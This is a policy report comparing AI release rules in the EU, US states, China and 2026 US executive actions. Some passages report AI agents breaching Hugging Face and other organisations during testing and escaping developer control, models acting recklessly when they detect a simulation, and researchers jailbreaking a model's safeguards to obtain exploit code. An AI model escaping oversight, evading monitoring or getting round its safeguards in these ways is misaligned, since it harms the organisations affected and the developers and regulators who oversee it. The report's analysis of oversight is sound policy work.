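Tests are most useful for finding danger. One valid demonstration is enough to prove that a model can do something harmful, however many other runs were clean. But an apparent demonstration can be wrong if testers mistake a flaw in the test for a skill, or if the model acts recklessly only because it detects that the scenario is simulated, so the developer should have a chance to challenge the finding. An authority could act on such evidence under notification as well as licensing, if the evidence arrived in time.

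Ruling danger out is much harder. Clean results show at most that testers with a certain amount of time and access found nothing in a version of the model that the developer may soon change. In the earlier worked comparison, approval without a useful recall had to catch about 56% of dangerous models to be worth its delays. Nobody knows whether current tests catch that many, because nobody has a full list of the dangerous models they missed. If the public took approval to mean "safe", people would be more confident than the evidence justifies.

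Safeguards are easier to check than a model's safety in general, because each has a specific purpose and testers can attack it directly. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and controls could cut that tendency by more than a factor of 100. It also says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both results are the company's own, but outside testers could repeat the tests on the version that customers use.

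Even a strong safeguard protects only where the developer has switched it on, and attackers will keep trying to break it after release. An authority would therefore have to repeat its test attacks at intervals. Medical devices offer little experience to copy. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release.

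## AI rules in force in Europe, US states and China

The AI laws of the European Union and the US states let a developer release a frontier model without asking permission, though officials can intervene to stop it. The developer must notify an authority or publish safety information, and must report serious incidents. Chinese officials call their process "filing", but a company must wait until the filing is complete before offering a chatbot to the public in China. All these rules are recent, and most of the evidence on the Western ones comes from a few months of 2026.

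### When a model comes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. According to the consulting firm EY (2025), a model falls into this group once its training uses 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also add models below that threshold based on what they can do or how widely people use them.

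Under *Article 52* of the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that it will. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can calculate in advance that it will reach the limit, so its notice may be due before training starts. Officials then learn of the model much earlier than they would under a rule tied to release.

The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If it fails to persuade the Commission, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model that the developer did not report, sometimes after an alert from its panel of 60 independent experts. The developer then has to wait six months and bring new reasons before asking for a reassessment. This lets the Commission cover a small but capable model, although it has to find out about the model first.

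Notice doesn't start a waiting period. The developer may finish training and release the model while the Commission is still reading the file.

Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attack, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, manipulation and loss of control among the systemic risks.

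A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. Developers that sign it give the Commission a report on each new model by the time the model goes on sale, explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, but no official has to accept it before release. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

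### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

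Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission may also "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that ignores the request.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out how the European Commission will use some of these powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission tests a model, it can ask for the weights, the source code and every kind of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity. This makes the results more reliable, because a developer that could see the tests might train its next model to pass them. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider their business ties to developers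 over at least the previous 12 months.

The same regulation contains the closest thing in EU law to a veto over a frontier model. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The case must involve a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must find, on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. In practice the two conditions may often coincide, because a developer that fails to reduce a serious systemic risk is breaking the Act.

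This is still very different from drug approval, because the Commission has to notice the problem, gather evidence and issue a decision it can defend in court. It may have months to do so if the developer gave notice when training began, but very little time if the danger first appears in tests a week before release.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). For the first year it held "technical compliance dialogues", in which developers answered questions and adjusted their practices. The Commission still prefers these talks and reserves its formal powers for cases where they fail.

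After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Commission's first formal requests went to leading developers around the world and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release.

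| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 9 October | Its expert panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | The commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, announces that the AI Office has sent requests for information |
| 6 November | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents |
| 24 November | It receives their replies |
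| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that it plans formal proceedings |

The date of the replies comes from *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, published by KultureGeek, a minor French outlet. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* relied on unnamed sources, who expected the proceedings to open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. In October, some outlets had described those requests as an investigation, but four months after its powers began, the Commission had not fined anyone or restricted a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, before the AI Office had announced any formal request.

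Virkkunen's account of the incident reports is the most useful evidence so far on how well notification works. She told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The November questions therefore covered basic facts, such as how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

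It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek points to Article 55 as a basis for this, because it requires developers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it.

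The Commission's position makes sense as policy, because the worst accidents so far happened in tests. But much of the activity at Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and a court might doubt that a law about placing models on the market covers it. If the Commission loses, the EU will learn about large models early but be able to do little about them until release.

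Staffing is the other weakness. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Pour Demain, an advocacy group, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In November 2026, Pour Demain and others warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. That request is reasonable whatever one thinks of the staffing figure. The Commission already has the legal right to test models with deep access, but it may lack the people to do so.

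### Stricter checks for less powerful products

On paper, the AI Act is stricter about some much simpler software. A program that sorts job applications counts as a "high-risk system", and its maker must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The maker checks the product against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of compliance, attaches the CE mark used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the product in an EU database. Under Article 83, national officials can act against a product that lacks the mark or declaration, and can have it taken off the market if the maker doesn't fix the fault.

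For most of these systems, though, the maker carries out the assessment itself before selling the system, and nobody else checks it first. An outside body has to certify some biometric systems, along with AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside certification. Those are the only cases in which someone else can refuse certification, so they are the Act's nearest equivalent to an approval regime.

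The rules for frontier models differ because a law can list what to check in a hiring program, such as the quality of its data and whether a person can overrule it, but officials have no comparable list for a general-purpose model. Nobody can yet compare the results of the two approaches because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

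### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish a shorter report, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, although CalMatters (2025) describes the law as targeting only the large companies.

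A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, which the Assembly's analysis summarises as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The Assembly's analysis notes that the bill set no particular standard. Developers had to explain whether and how they assess the risks, so even a weak plan could comply.

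The main legal pressure on large developers comes from their own promises. If one breaks its published framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This may encourage developers to promise less or to keep their promises too vague to break. The penalty is also small enough that bad publicity may worry a large company more. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty is 3%.

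Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the summary of *SB 53*. California's law therefore covers internal use explicitly, while the European Commission has to rely on a disputed reading of its law.

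But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes injury or death. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody, fell into neither category. Even if the breach did count, the report would not have been due until 4 August, 19 days after Hugging Face made the breach public. That assumes the 15 days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents.

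Outsiders can't yet tell how well developers comply. They can read what developers publish, but the law exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports from public records requests, according to its text on Counsel Stack. Officials can share these documents with legislators and the governor, sometimes in redacted form. The first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, the public can't check whether developers report what goes wrong, and the poor record of clinical trial sponsors is a reason not to assume that they do.

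New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the only provision that could have made a release illegal because the model was dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed it and brought the law close to California's SB 53. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, which is less time than SB 53 allows. It also creates an AI office inside the state's financial regulator and sets penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

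Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which neither of the other two states requires. The main weakness of a disclosure law is that readers have to trust the company's account, and an auditor can check that account by comparing what the developer did with what it promised. The audits' value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor and how much the developer has to show. A developer that hires its own auditor could create the same conflict of interest as Boeing's in-house checks for the FAA. Some companies also release several models a year, so an annual audit may reach a model only after users have moved on to the next one.

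The three laws overlap, so a developer that meets the strictest deadline and publishes one framework can probably satisfy most of what each law requires. Congress could still override the laws, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a federal bill under revision that month would displace only weaker state laws.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

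California's compute threshold comes from an earlier federal rule. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, their security, who held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters too.

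The order gave the government no power to block a release and set no waiting period. Few if any models had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when it was signed. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of that year, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the duty to report plans mattered more at first than the duty to report on finished models. The Biden administration announced in January 2024 that it was using the order to compel reports, and in September the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to collect them quarterly. The department never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

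Because the government kept the reports confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether they changed an official's decision or a developer's behaviour. The order showed that a reporting duty can start within months of the decision to impose one. Ending it took only a day, and federal officials who wanted to restrict a model in 2026 had to use other powers.

### Filing as permission in China

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China but exempt research and internal company use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

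China's filing procedure for generative AI comes from older rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a user. Under those rules, a company notifies officials by filing within ten working days after its service starts, and officials have 30 working days to accept a complete application. For generative AI, officials turned this notification procedure into de facto licensing. The company applies to the provincial office of the regulator, which examines the documents and tests the model. The national office then reviews the case, and the company waits for acceptance before opening the service to the public. This is closer to an approval regime than anything in the EU's rules for frontier models.

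A technical standard from February 2024 sets the tests and lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy and business secrets. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of ordinary questions, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

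By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services, including 238 that year, or between four and five a week. Provincial offices had also used a lighter procedure to register 105 applications built on models that had already been through the regulator's process. A permission system can evidently handle large numbers of products if the tests are standardised and cheap. It helps that companies do most of the testing and provincial offices share the work.

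Waiting times are harder to establish. The regulator's public list gives the date it accepted a service but not the date of the application, so outsiders can't calculate an average. Baidu, a large Chinese internet company, presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public more than five months later, on 31 August. The rules weren't yet in force for most of that time, so the wait is weak evidence of how long a review takes now. Companies have since described waits of several months, sometimes with more than one attempt.

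Chinese developers have continued to produce strong models under these rules, which is evidence against the claim that any permission requirement stops innovation. However, the rules exempt research, so developers can keep working on a model while they wait to offer it to the public. The count of accepted services also leaves out companies that gave up or never applied. Without a similar country that had no filing rule to compare with China, nobody can say how many services China lost.

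The system offers even less evidence about catastrophic risk. Its tests measure what a chatbot says, and a model that gives acceptable answers to every political question may still be able to break into a computer network. A model can also pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which might be tolerable for rude or biased text but is far too many if the answers are working instructions for a weapon. Because the rules exempt internal use, they would not have applied to an accident like the Hugging Face breach.

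Chinese officials can already refuse approval, and they could add tests of dangerous capabilities to the process. They can also use this power to keep a chatbot off the market for its political answers. To avoid this, an approval law elsewhere would have to limit the grounds for refusal. In the United States, the courts' presumption against prior restraint might require such limits anyway.

### The regimes compared

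| Regime | Trigger | What the developer must do | If officials do nothing | Powers after release | Record by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, frontier models | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Notify the Commission within two weeks; assess risks; report serious incidents | The model goes out | Test, restrict or recall the model; fine up to 3% of sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information; no fine or restriction |
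| EU, high-risk systems | Listed uses, such as hiring | Complete a conformity assessment, usually its own | The product goes out once the assessment is complete | Order corrections, ban or recall | Rules start in December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and a report on each model; report incidents to the state within 15 days | The model goes out | Penalties up to $1 million per violation | First state report due in January 2027 |
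| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Publish a framework; report incidents to the state within 72 hours | The model goes out | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo annual audits from 2028 | The model goes out | Penalties | Audits not yet begun |
| US, Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological models | Report training plans, security and test results to the Department of Commerce | The model went out | No recall power | Revoked in January 2025; reports kept confidential |
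| China, generative AI filing | Public services that could influence opinion | Submit a security assessment and test results to provincial and national regulators | The service stays closed to the public | Order corrections or suspend the service | 302 services accepted by the end of 2024 |

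## The United States government's reviews and restrictions of AI models in 2026

By 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring permission to release an AI model, and President Trump had revoked the federal reporting requirement on his first day back in office. His administration nevertheless restricted one leading developer's models in June 2026 and delayed another's. These events are the closest thing so far to a trial of American licensing, although nobody designed them as one. Much of the evidence about them comes from the companies involved and from unnamed officials.

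### From an FDA comparison to a voluntary order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would at first give its new model Mythos only to selected partners. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and early access would let the partners repair their systems before other people had the model, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials began planning how to vet such models. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the plan to the FDA's approval of drugs.

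Under the draft executive order, developers would have volunteered 90 days of access to their most capable models before launch. Unlike drug approval, this review would not have been a requirement for release, and a clause ruled out using the order to create mandatory licensing (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, because the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser, had each spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

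Görgen objects to Hassett's comparison because Congress created the FDA, the public can comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The draft would have given the testing to the National Security Agency, whose work is mostly classified. Unlike the FDA's rules, the draft also would not have made testing mandatory or let the government block a release.

On 2 June Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up the following process.

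1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on will be covered.
3. If it will be, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
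4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days come before the partners receive the model, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. The order sets no interval between the partners' receiving the model and its public release, and it doesn't provide for any decision at the end of the review. If officials found a serious danger, they could tell the developer, but section 3 gives them no power to stop the release. The arrangement is in substance voluntary notification with access for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that it could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is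 too short.

Section 3 also contains a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice,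 so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person worldwide.

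Whether answering a foreign user's question counts as an export is also disputed. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling such use a "release" of the technology is a stretch, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can collect a model's answers and train a copy on them.

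In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal theory at least plausible, because some answers, such as working attack code, might be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the model from giving such answers. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide.

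### What the evidence showed

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon competes with Anthropic, but as Rozenshtein points out, it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it also stood to lose from the order.

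According to Sacks, the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. He says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a last resort. If he is right, the case shows why a government needs the power to stop a release when the developer won't.

Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted a security researcher who had seen the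 findings and thought Amazon's team had asked the model what ordinary defenders would ask.

If Anthropic's retests are right, the order denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. However, the company ran those tests itself, and the government has not published its own evidence. The retests also show only that these particular outputs were harmless. A method that defeats a safeguard for minor flaws might also defeat it for serious ones, although Anthropic says nobody had found a bypass that worked broadly.

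Anthropic says that American and British officials helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the government had already had a chance to find the problem. The company also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre has since examined the original and improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The department may have acted before asking its testers, or it may have had information that they lacked. Either way, the earlier review did not protect Anthropic, because it had not led to a formal decision that the company could rely on.

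The government and Anthropic disagreed more about how a government should block a model than about whether it should be able to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company objected that the power to block a model should come from a statute, with clear and fair procedures.

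On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that, in his letter lifting the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on the release of future models.

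### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. Axios's source gave the model's "Mythos-like" abilities as the reason; nobody had reported a bypass this time. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model first.

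OpenAI complied on 26 June. It proposed customers, and the government gave feedback on the names (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The Commerce Department's centre evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions (Quartz, 2026). The general release followed about two weeks later.

Two weeks is much shorter than the FDA's eight to twelve months, which suggests that a government can review a frontier model without delaying its release for long. But outsiders don't know what the testers examined in that time, so they can't judge how much the delay improved safety.

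The government's control over customers is harder to defend by analogy with medicines. The FDA can restrict how a risky drug is distributed, but it doesn't normally review a company's list of buyers. A short trial with trusted users makes sense when a model could help attackers, because it gives defenders time to repair their software first. But control over access also gives officials a valuable favour to hand out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI said publicly that the arrangement should not become the long-term default.

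The order against Anthropic may be part of why OpenAI gave in, but Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before that order.

### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

Officials finished the framework required by Executive Order 14409 by 1 August and briefed companies on it on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House kept the document secret, and more than a month later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported still no sign of a publication date. CBS News also reported that companies did not have to reveal their results or whether they had taken part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive".

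The exact tests and their results should stay secret because developers could game the tests and attackers could use the findings. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts this but points out that the government published the key length at which encryption products became subject to export controls, while keeping its own methods classified. A framework for AI could similarly state which abilities lead to a review.

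De Mooy also asks what happens when the 30 days run out. The order doesn't specify when the period starts or whether officials can extend it. She wants developers to be allowed to release the model at the deadline unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. This would make the scheme clearly one of notification with a waiting period. Without such a rule, a developer doesn't know whether it may proceed if officials haven't responded by the deadline.

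Secrecy probably helps large companies too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from both left and right wanted the framework published. A small developer can't prepare for tests it has never seen, whereas a company that has been through the process knows what officials asked for. Large drug companies similarly benefited from the FDA's familiarity with them, but newcomers could at least read the FDA's rules.

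On 29 September, after a summer of reports about AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord gives officials no veto, and by November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were complying. An auditor might find problems that officials miss, especially problems inside a company, but the accord does not specify what the government would do about them.

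### Who does the testing

The centre that evaluated GPT-5.6 was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the start of 2026 and was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the Commerce Department, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April a new director left within days of arriving. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

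In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

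Critics told AP that the White House might distort the centre's findings for political reasons or tone them down to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result. But if it did, outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because the centre no longer publishes its reports.

The dispute with Anthropic explains some of the suspicion. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is evidence against the idea that officials were only retaliating against Anthropic. Still, OpenAI received a request and kept its existing models and customers, while Anthropic had to withdraw two models that people were already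 using.

### Whether this became licensing

The order of 2 June was voluntary on paper, but what officials did over the following month came much closer to de facto licensing.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding order | Request |
| Timing | Before trusted partners get the model | Three days after release | Before release |
| Standard the developer had to meet | Classified | Never published | Never published |
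| Who could use the model meanwhile | Government testers | At first nobody; trusted partners could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | Customers cleared by the government |
| Outcome | No decision required | Back after 19 days, with promises about future models | Public release after about two weeks |

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called it "informal" licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* went further, saying that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model.

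These descriptions are fair for the most capable American models in June and early July. Anthropic could release Fable 5 without permission but could not keep it available once officials objected, and OpenAI waited for the government before its general release. It is less clear that permission became a general rule. The evidence covers two companies over about a month, and both had models with exceptional hacking abilities. No developer is publicly known to have declined the review and released a covered model anyway, which would be the clearest test. Since August, the framework's secrecy has also made it hard to tell whether companies take part willingly or because they are afraid to refuse.

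If it was licensing, it lacked much of what makes drug approval useful. Drug companies know roughly what evidence the FDA will demand, but the administration revealed no standard, so it gave up the advantage that Henry and Ottaviani found in committing to one early. Developers also got no assurance that a model that passed would stay on the market. But the arrangement was quicker to create than a new agency, and it could respond to a danger that Congress had not yet passed a law about.

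### The free-speech objection

If Congress required permission to publish a model, developers could argue that the law was a prior restraint on speech and violated the First Amendment. The closest precedent concerns the same export regulations that the government used against Anthropic. In the 1990s, the regulations required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before posting the source code of an encryption program online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the code was speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The panel struck down the licence requirement because officials had almost unlimited discretion and the rules lacked adequate time limits and court review. The decision is not binding, because the court later withdrew it so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before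 a final ruling.

An AI developer could make a similar argument about publishing weights, which researchers study and build on. Users could add that they have a right to receive a model's answers, and that an official who can block a chatbot for being dangerous might also block it for its opinions. The customer who sued over Fable 5 argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from some government controls. Harvard Law Review connects that protection with First Amendment values, but notes that the export law used against Anthropic has no such protection.

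The main reply is that a licence can regulate what a model does without regulating what anyone says. People don't read a model's billions of weights to learn its author's ideas, and the *Bernstein* panel limited its ruling to source code that people can read. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government could use the same reasoning to defend a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, but it would find a test of the model's political answers much harder to defend.

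This reply is stronger when a company runs a model on its own servers than when it publishes the weights for anyone to examine. Published weights also cannot be recalled, so the government's safety argument for a licence may be strongest in the same cases where the free-speech claim against it is strongest.

An approval law's procedure could matter as much as the definition of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to license films only if the censor decided quickly and then went to court to justify any refusal. If judges applied that rule to AI models, officials couldn't keep a model off the market by failing to decide, and an approval law would have to work more like notification with a waiting period. Courts demand less of licences that don't depend on the content of speech, so a legislature would have more freedom if the tests it required covered only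 what a model can do.

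## What current proposals would require, and who supports them

None of the restrictions that the US government placed on AI models in 2026 came from a law about AI. Members of Congress and several developers have proposed such laws, but none had been enacted by 4 December 2026. Supporters usually compare their plans to a familiar agency, such as the FDA, the FAA or FINRA. These comparisons can mislead, because a plan compared to an agency that must approve products before release may allow an AI model to be released unless somebody objects.

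### Where the idea came from

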